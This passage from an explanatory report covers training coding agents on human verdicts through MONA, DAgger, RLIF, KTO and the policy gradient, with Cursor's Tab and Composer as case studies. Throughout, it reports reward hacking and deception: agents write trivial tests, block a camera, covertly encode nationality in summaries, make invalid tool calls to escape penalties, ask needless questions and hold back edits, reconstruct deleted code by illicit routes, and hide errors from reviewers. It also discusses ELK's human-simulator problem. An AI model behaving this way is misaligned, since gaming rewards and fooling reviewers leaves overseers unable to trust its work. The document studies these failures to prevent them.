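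In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour in a coding task. A model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

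Their remedy is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step *i* to increase the sum of all rewards from then on:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA adjusts it to increase only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. Writing trivial tests at step 1 makes step 2 easier, but that no longer adds anything to the reward for step 1.

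The clearest numbers come from a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and get almost twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

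In that experiment, the forecasts came from a policy already known to behave well, and a maintainer couldn't provide forecasts nearly that good. Heath replaced them with forecasts from a learned model. The best run still showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the learned forecasts rather than the short training.

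MONA will normally earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and some of that loss is deliberate. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them. It wasn't allowed to use the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, while ordinary training led the model to score higher by covertly including nationality in its summaries. But MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring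 and fixing individual problems is enough for those systems.

The benefit also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the forecasts. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the reward hacking came back. But a reviewer who judges early can reward a single step that merely sounds good, and MONA doesn't protect against this. Liang and colleagues, whose work Farquhar and colleagues discuss, therefore propose showing reviewers simulated consequences before they judge instead. A maintainer using MONA would approve the agent's tests before seeing any code and would not revise that verdict when the code passed them.

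### One refusal in six forms

Suppose a program crashes when a user leaves the date field empty. The agent wraps the date parser in a handler that catches every error and returns nothing. The crash stops and the tests pass, but the program now also silently ignores malformed dates. The maintainer rejects the pull request and could record the rejection in any of these forms.

| Form | What the maintainer records | What a learner can infer | What stays open |
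|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reject | Something about the change or its circumstances was unacceptable | Which part, how serious it was, and whether the code was the problem |
| Comparison | Prefers another attempt, which checks for an empty field | The other attempt is better | Whether either is good enough to merge |
| Score | 4 out of 10 | The change is worse than one this maintainer scored 7 | What a 4 from somebody else would mean |
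| Correction | Replaces the handler with a check for an empty field | One version that the maintainer would accept | Which of the edited lines mattered, and what other fixes would do |
| Takeover | Stops the agent at turn 30 and finishes the fix | Roughly when the work went wrong, and one way to continue | Whether the mistake was at turn 30 or much earlier |
| Written reason | "This hides malformed dates. Check for an empty field." | A requirement that also applies to other code | Other objections, and whether this one decided the matter |

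A comparison spares the maintainer from deciding what a score of 4 means, but requires reading two pull requests to give one verdict. Scores can also shift with the reviewer's expectations, as they did for the virtual dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. A correction takes the most work, but it gives the developer an example that supervised fine-tuning can use directly, whereas the agent learns only what to avoid from a bare refusal.

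### Learning from corrections and takeovers

An agent that learns only from examples of good work rarely sees what to do after a mistake. Its first mistake puts it in a situation the examples don't cover, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 1% at each of 64 turns. An agent that recovers at once will spend less than one turn per task off course on average, while one that never recovers will spend about 17.

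The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner chooses some or all of the actions, an expert labels each situation reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. In the worst case, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. The original experiments included steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

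Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied this to coding agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. A small model and a stronger teacher took turns at random within each task, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. The teacher also supplied its preferred action at every turn. After this training, the small model solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts and 11.2% before training. A larger model solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% after fine-tuning. These scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between training methods is still useful.

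The teacher was a model. A maintainer could not have done its job, because one pass through the 2,338 training tasks, at 64 turns each, would need about 150,000 corrections. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) also objects that DAgger trusts the teacher completely and makes it correct each step immediately, although many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later. A maintainer would have the same trouble judging an agent's decision to open an apparently irrelevant file.

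With takeovers, a person watches the agent and steps in only when necessary. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeovers themselves as the training signal, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes just before a collision has shown that something went wrong, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people take over. Across the paper's simulated tasks, RLIF performed two to three times better on average than the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage grew when the expert's corrections were poor. The method works only if people tend to take over when the agent is doing badly.

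Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not somebody stepped in. People tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while. So the −1 in RLIF often penalizes an action that was no worse than usual, although reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to the steps that led there. A maintainer who interrupts a coding agent at turn 30 may likewise be reacting to ten turns without progress.

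The participants' corrections were often poor as well, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring and give it a small bonus. They keep the bonus from raising the estimated value of the steps before the takeover, because otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble so that a person would take over. Their method's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

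Robot developers already combine takeovers with verdicts on results. For *π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots did more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often. The method used both signals, so this result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses for comparison a version of this method that counts every moment of human control as good, which would also reward the clumsy corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed.

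The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions of people using web-browsing agents and found habits ranging from hands-off supervision to taking over completely. If a hands-off user doesn't step in, that is only weak evidence that the agent did well. Users of coding agents tend to be more vocal and, according to *SWE-chat* (2026), push back in nearly every other turn, so developers could collect many corrections without asking for any.

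*OopsieRecover* (2026) adds an explanation to each takeover. It stores the robot's last few steps before the person took over, the person's actions, and a description and category of the correction. A similar record for the date bug would contain the turns in which the agent wrote the handler, the maintainer's replacement, and a note that the handler hid malformed dates.

### What a refusal rules out

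Suppose the refused change has five features that a maintainer might object to: the broad error handler, a missing test, unusual formatting, a long description and an AI author. Suppose also that one objection is enough for a refusal. The maintainer could then have any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of objections. A refusal without a reason rules out only the combination with no objections, which leaves 31. If the maintainer names the handler, 16 remain. If the maintainer also accepts a version that differs only in lacking the handler, one remains, because none of the other four features can have been an objection. Real maintainers weigh defects against each other and make mistakes, so a developer would need more than one such pair of versions, but they would still learn far more from the pair than from two unrelated refusals.

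In practice, a rejection is even harder to interpret, because it often has little to do with the work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests by agents. In 38% of cases, no person had meaningfully reviewed the change, and only 22% were rejected for reasons in the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, visible failures by the agent explained 126 of 353 rejections, or 35.7%. The share was 24.2% for the coding agent Devin and 47.8% for OpenAI's Codex, so the same reward of 0 would mean different things for different agents. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) sorts 306 unmerged fixes into 14 reasons. Some were passed over for another pull request, some addressed a minor issue, and in 23 cases the service running the agent had failed. As *VeeReview* points out, the researchers had to reconstruct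 these reasons after the decision.

A developer who gives a reward of 0 to every closed pull request would therefore penalise a lot of work that nobody had faulted. Adding a third verdict, "closed without judging the work", would let the developer leave those cases out of training, and the maintainer could choose it in a second.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A maintainer's written reason for rejecting a change is less useful if it isn't the real reason. People may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, or notice the defect only after deciding. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examines 654 rejected pull requests, including some by people, and finds that 67.9% had no clear feedback from a reviewer. Some reviewers of agents' work said they distrusted AI-generated code, and others may have felt the same distrust but complained about formatting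 instead. METR's blind reviews guarded against this motive. In *Human judgment in the agent improvement loop*, a guide from the software company LangChain, Verma similarly objects that user surveys measure what people say rather than what they do.

Changing one input at a time can show whether it affected a decision. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality in tests of their loan model, whose summaries had rarely triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model then performed much worse, so its decisions had depended on nationality, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

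The paired test for long descriptions can also check whether a maintainer's stated reason explains the refusals, using two versions that differ only in the defect the maintainer named. If fixing the defect raises acceptance from 20% to 70%, the stated reason explains most of the refusals, and about 15 verdicts on each version would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If acceptance rises only to 25%, the maintainers have other objections that they aren't writing down.

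A reason can also be worth recording when it didn't drive the decision. Suppose a maintainer refuses the date fix out of distrust of AI but correctly notes that it hides malformed dates. The note describes a real failure to meet the standard, whereas the refusal alone would teach the agent nothing about the code. A reason is harmful when it is a pretext unrelated to the standard, such as a complaint about formatting from someone who would have refused the change anyway. An agent trained on that reason would learn to tidy its formatting, but its pull requests would be refused as often as before.

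## Training an agent directly on verdicts

A developer who has a record of merges and refusals can train an agent on it without an automated judge. The simplest method trains only on the accepted work. Two others, KTO and the policy gradient, also use the refused work. The other main difference between the three methods is how recent the verdicts have to be.

### Fine-tuning on accepted work

The agent attempts a batch of tasks, the maintainer accepts or refuses each attempt, and the developer deletes the refused ones. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy to reproduce the accepted attempts. If the policy learned to copy these perfectly, its new attempts would contain the same share of good work. Suppose a quarter of the agent's attempts are good, and the maintainer accepts 70% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones. Then 44% of the accepted attempts are good. Repeating the procedure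 with new attempts and new verdicts would raise the share to 64% and then to 81%.

The method wastes a lot of the maintainer's work. If all eight attempts at a bug fail, the policy learns nothing from the maintainer's eight reviews. GitHub met a related problem when it built a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Its developers first trained the model on internal pull requests, which show only finished changes and contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Fine-tuning on recordings of real editing sessions worked much better, but the developers concluded that fine-tuning still couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad.

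Removing criticised responses from the training data can make a model worse. *The Verification Horizon* reports experiments on 125,528 records of senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. Fine-tuning on all of them gave an average score of 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the responses that engineers had criticised lowered the score to 37.2%, and leaving out whole sessions that had ended in failure brought no significant gain. Giving the criticised responses 80% of the normal weight raised the score to 44.4%, but giving them half the normal weight lowered it to 35.1%. The scores vary so irregularly that some of the differences may be noise. Still, a criticised response can contain a lot of competent work, which the model can't learn from if the response is removed.

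### Learning from refusals with KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each output. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired the formula. The developer first saves a frozen copy of the policy, called the reference model. For each attempt *y* at a task *x*, the algorithm then calculates how much more likely the attempt has become since training began:

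*r* = log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current policy produces *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the reference model. The algorithm compares *r* with a reference point *z*, which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training then tries to reduce a loss, which for each attempt is

accepted: *w*_A × [1 − *S*(*β*(*r* − *z*))]

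refused: *w*_R × [1 − *S*(*β*(*z* − *r*))]

*S* is the logistic function, *S*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*u*), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls when accepted attempts become more likely than the reference point and refused ones less likely. If the policy makes accepted attempts more likely in a crude way that changes all its output, *z* also rises and the loss hardly falls. The policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes the accepted attempts.

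The weights *w*_A and *w*_R correct for unequal numbers of verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the accepted examples a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of the refused ones. If a maintainer has accepted 200 pull requests and refused 800, and *w*_R is 1, then *w*_A should be between 4 and 6.

The researchers compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs in which people preferred one. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. They recommend KTO for accept-or-reject data, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other, but expect DPO to do better on comparisons with little noise and few contradictions. These experiments used single answers to prompts, and GPT-4 judged many of the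 answers, so they are weaker evidence about agents trained on a maintainer's verdicts.

Examples far from the reference point also have little effect in KTO, because *S* is almost flat there. With the usual *β* of 0.1, an accepted attempt whose *r* is 60 below *z* has about 1% of the influence of one at *z*. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the policy from learning a correct solution that is difficult for it. The problem may be worse for agents, because *r* adds up over everything the agent writes. In an attempt of 10,000 tokens, an average change of 0.6% in each token's probability can move *r* by 60.

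*The Verification Horizon* describes a version that applies KTO to shorter stretches, each covering the agent's response to one request. The engineers hadn't labelled anything, so a language model classified each of their messages as positive, neutral or negative about the agent's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Positive messages were rare because satisfied engineers usually just asked for the next thing. The researchers applied KTO to the positive and negative stretches and ordinary fine-tuning to the neutral ones. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after fine-tuning on everything. It scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%.

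This method still partly relies on a learned judge, because a classifier interprets what each engineer meant. This is easier than predicting a verdict because the classifier has the engineer's words to work from, but it can still misread them. "Now add a test" could mean that the engineer is satisfied or that the agent forgot the test. The researchers told the classifier to choose neutral when the meaning was unclear.

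### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning uses the *policy gradient*, the change to the model's weights that would increase the average reward fastest. If *J* is the average reward and *R*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for producing *y* in situation *x*, then

∇*J* = E[ *R*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) ]

The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest, and E means an average over the situations the policy encounters and the outputs it produces in them. For each output, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make that output more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results.

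The formula comes from taking the gradient of the average reward, which in a given situation *x* is the sum of π(*y* | *x*)*R*(*x*, *y*) over all possible outputs *y*. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the reward for any particular output. The gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the sum is the average of the reward times the gradient of log π, taken over outputs that the policy itself produces. A developer can estimate that average from real attempts and their verdicts, so training needs neither a formula for how the maintainer decides nor a learned judge.

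Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward across attempts at the same task. If the maintainer accepts two of eight attempts, the average is 0.25, so each accepted attempt counts as +0.75 and each refused one as −0.25. Without a baseline, refused attempts with a reward of 0 have no effect, and the update points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the accepted attempts. With a baseline, the agent also learns from refused attempts, and each update is less noisy.

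Averaging over eight attempts takes eight verdicts on the same task, but a user of a coding tool normally sees one attempt and gives one verdict. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the training software's developers faced this problem when they built an open version of Cursor's method. They stopped comparing attempts within groups, accepted noisier updates, and limited how much each update could change the policy.

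Old verdicts are also a problem because the formula averages over outputs of the current policy, and after an update the recorded attempts come from an earlier one. Researchers call data from the current policy *on-policy*. Suppose training has reduced broad error handlers from 20% of the agent's fixes to 1%. Old verdicts would keep penalising a habit that has almost disappeared and would not cover whatever the agent now does instead. Fine-tuning and KTO can use verdicts collected months ago, although those verdicts also become less relevant as the agent changes.

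### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, has to decide whether to suggest anything. A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes the code so far isn't enough to predict the next edit. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot filtered its suggestions with a separate, small statistical model. This filter had 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score was below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with the policy gradient.

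In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a policy that maximises reward stays silent below that. To set any other threshold *t*, the developer can give 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection:

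(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. If the reward is *A* for an acceptance and −*C* for a rejection, the threshold is *C*/(*A* + *C*), so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. Choosing 25% amounts to deciding that one useful suggestion is worth three interruptions. The developer has to make that judgment because it can't be derived from the verdicts. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

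Cursor released the new model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from fewer interruptions, as we would expect given the reward for silence.

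GitHub got a similar result by using a large model, rather than programmers' own verdicts, to grade suggestions during reinforcement learning. Its November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions overall. The two products had different users and starting points, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. But GitHub's result means Tab's figures aren't evidence that direct verdicts are necessary.

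A model can also raise its accept rate by suggesting less. Cognition, which makes a competing editor, describes in *Windsurf Tab v2* how it kept the frequency of suggestions constant and measured how much code programmers accepted. It also found that some users called the same model too aggressive and others not bold enough, so it let them choose, which amounts to letting each user set *t*. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that optimising for acceptance had favoured many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to count accepted characters that stayed in the code as well. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced long completions full of comments instead, which GitHub had to penalise.

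### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later used the same approach for its coding agent, Composer. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product is now called Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The account below dates from March 2026.

Cursor trains its Composer model mostly in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes groups of attempts at the same problem, with rewards for correct and concise code that follows good engineering practice. Users are harder to simulate than computers, and a model trained to imitate them would add its own errors, so Cursor also trains on what real users do. It releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into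 rewards, and updates the weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that even with this data, the reward is noisy and needs large batches. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

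Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error. The first two measures also come from the same kinds of user behaviour that the training rewards, so they are stronger evidence that the agent learned to earn those rewards than that its code improved. An agent could raise the first figure by attempting only safe edits, as an autocomplete model can raise its accept rate by suggesting less.

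### Two ways to avoid a bad verdict

Composer did in fact learn to avoid risky edits, and it found another way to escape bad verdicts as well. Cursor hasn't published the rewards involved, so suppose that successful work earns 1 and failed work earns −1. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earned −0.6 on average. Because Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, an attempt containing one had no effect on training, as if it had earned 0. The agent therefore did better by making an invalid call whenever its chance of success was below one half. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because probabilities have to add up to 1, invalid calls became more likely even though nothing rewarded them directly.

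Once the developers counted invalid calls as failures, an honest attempt with any chance *p* of success was better than an invalid call, because its expected reward of 2*p* − 1 was greater than −1.

The other problem arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The agent learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. With the rewards above, a question earns 0 and an edit earns 2*p* − 1, so asking earns more reward whenever *p* is below one half. This is the same calculation as in Tab, where Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when it was unsure. Some clarifying questions are useful. If the maintainer hasn't said what should happen to malformed dates, the agent should ask before changing the parser.

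But Composer's incentive to ask questions never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues write that, left unchecked, "editing rates decrease precipitously". They don't describe the flaw in the reward, but asking questions without a penalty could have this effect even when the agent is fairly confident. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 and a failed edit loses 1, and an edit has a 60% chance of success now and an 80% chance after the user answers a question. Editing now earns 0.2 on average, while asking first earns 0.6. A second question that raises the chance to 85% is also worth asking, as is any later question that raises it further. A small penalty for each question would stop this once the answers no longer helped enough. For example, a penalty of 0.15 would outweigh the 0.1 gained from the second question. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

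In both cases the agent exploited the rule that converts people's behaviour into rewards. Direct training needs such a rule even without a learned judge. In RLinf's system, for example, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Training on this rule could teach a model to avoid suggestions that take a while to read, even when they are right.

The invalid calls also show that leaving examples out of training is safe only if the agent can't influence which ones are left out. Letting maintainers mark a pull request "closed without judging the work" spares the agent unfair penalties. But if they use that verdict for changes that are too long to read, the agent can learn to submit enormous changes whenever it expects to fail. The developer could exclude closures caused by a service failure, which the agent can't control, and count unreadably long changes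 as refusals.

### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes the exploits harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward accurately measures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

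The argument depends mostly on that condition, since reward hacking is a problem precisely when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Cursor caught the problem with Composer's questions by tracking how often the agent edited code, so they aren't a clear example of users exposing a hack, though users may well have found them annoying. Monitoring can also find cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program file to reconstruct the code it needed. The developers found both with automated monitoring tools.

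Users can expose only the failures they notice. Suppose a genuine fix for the date bug works 60% of the time, and users see the crash again when it fails. A handler that catches every error always stops the crash, but one user in ten notices that the program now ignores malformed dates. If the reward is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 otherwise, the genuine fix averages 0.6 and the handler 0.9. Users who don't notice the problem keep the edit and send no dissatisfied message, so the handler scores better on both of Cursor's measures. Flattering users could raise an agent's reward in a similar way.

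Some users will discover the missing dates later, but by then the agent will have been updated. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release more than 140 versions in a month. A complaint that arrives after a month would concern a much earlier version, and the developer would have to connect it to a particular edit before using it in training. Cursor's argument is much stronger for a failed command or an unanswered request, which the user sees at once. For hidden defects, the developer still needs tests or reviewers to look for them.

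### When direct training is affordable

Direct training with the policy gradient works best when verdicts take little effort to give and arrive quickly in large numbers. Tab handles 400 million requests a day and needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a visible suggestion and a verdict, two hours would bring more than 300,000 verdicts. A maintainer who reviews ten pull requests a day would need 100 days to supply one batch of 1,000, and the agent would have to stay unchanged for that time to keep the data on-policy.

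Fast verdicts must also be informative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) recommends choosing signals that are plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with users' long-term satisfaction. Its example is a heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's answer. Presses of Tab are plentiful, but programmers sometimes delete what they have accepted, so a press may not indicate long-term satisfaction.

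Even companies with many users don't rely on direct verdicts alone. Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulation, and GitHub chose a model grader partly so it could train on code for which nobody had recorded the right edit. RLinf's developers didn't have enough real users, so they used a language model to score the completions instead. On those scores, their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and beat a 32-billion-parameter model. They had built the system to learn directly from people, but this result shows only that it can learn from an automated judge.

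On long tasks, a single final verdict also teaches the agent little about any one step. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's developers therefore inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the agent had gone wrong, and recorded how it changed the model's probabilities. They then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. A maintainer's written reason could serve as the hint. The developer would insert "This hides malformed dates. Check for an empty field." just before the agent wrote the handler, and train the agent to make the better choice without it.

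A developer with only a few hundred verdicts can still use KTO or fine-tune on the accepted work, because neither method requires new verdicts after every update. Training on the maintainer's verdicts would improve the agent on problems similar to those already reviewed, but the developer would need verdicts on the updated agent's work to learn whether it had found a new way to get that work accepted.

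## When the agent learns what the reviewer will accept

People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by choosing the better of two short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports this as a case of a policy tricking its evaluators. The training used the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which a reward model learns to predict people's choices. A reward model that scored these clips highly would have been predicting those choices correctly, because viewers took the clips for real grasps. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

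A coding agent can fail in the same way even if the record contains every decision the maintainer made and each decision produces the intended reward. When Composer made invalid tool calls, it exploited a flaw in how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards, which the developers could repair. But when the maintainer's verdict is itself wrong, the reward still matches it, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. Tests with planted defects have shown that reviewers sometimes accept defective work, and over thousands of training attempts the agent can learn when they do.

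### Tracking the truth or predicting the reviewer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center use an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system protects a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carrying out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others produce an equally good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The researchers wanted to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there.

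A developer could train the reporter on simple cases that people fully understand and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, so training on those examples can't distinguish them. If the person is wrong, the human simulator scores better because it repeats the mistake.

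The same argument applies to a policy trained on a maintainer's verdicts. A truth-tracking policy submits the change it predicts will meet the standard, and a reviewer-predicting policy submits the change it predicts the maintainer will accept. Suppose both try to fix the same 1,000 bugs. For 950, the maintainer would accept the correct fix. For the other 50, the correct fix looks wrong to the maintainer and a defective one looks right. The truth-tracking policy produces 1,000 good changes, of which the maintainer accepts 950. The reviewer-predicting policy produces 950 good changes and 50 defective ones, and the maintainer accepts all 1,000, so training favours it. More verdicts from the same maintainer would only make its higher acceptance rate clearer.

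An agent can learn a reviewer-predicting policy without intending to deceive anyone. The policy can include a habit such as catching every error simply because the maintainer accepted work that showed it and training strengthened it. But the maintainer's mistakes have to be predictable, because random ones would reduce both policies' acceptances by about the same number.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry about the human simulator even if people make no mistakes during training. The human simulator and the direct translator would then score equally, and which one training produced would depend on which is easier to learn. The direct translator could well be harder. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, finding "the diamond" in its calculations may take more work than simulating a person who watches a video. The researchers considered favouring simpler or faster reporters,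 but they could describe a case where each approach would fail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Their remedies for mistakes in the data are closer to ordinary reviewing. A second AI system could point out how the person might be wrong, and training could skip the cases where the person then becomes unsure. Developers could also recheck the few verdicts that most strongly push the system towards simulating people. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the honest reporter needs. If it needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, and the maintainers in METR's study were far less consistent than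 that.

The researchers look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails. Their argument therefore shows that good verdicts don't guarantee a policy that tracks the truth, but it can't show how often training produces one that doesn't.

### When the reviewer sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyzed the case of a reviewer who sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and a person judges the agent's work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards a command's error messages. If the log doesn't mention an installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

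Let *s* be everything that happened in an attempt, *G*(*s*) its true value to the person, and *o* the part that the person saw. The person has some belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*) about how likely each possible course of events *s*′ is, given what they saw. They judge the attempt by its average value under that belief:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′)

The sum covers everything that could have happened. If the same events always leave the same log, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns *G*_obs, the value the attempt appears to have, instead of *G*.

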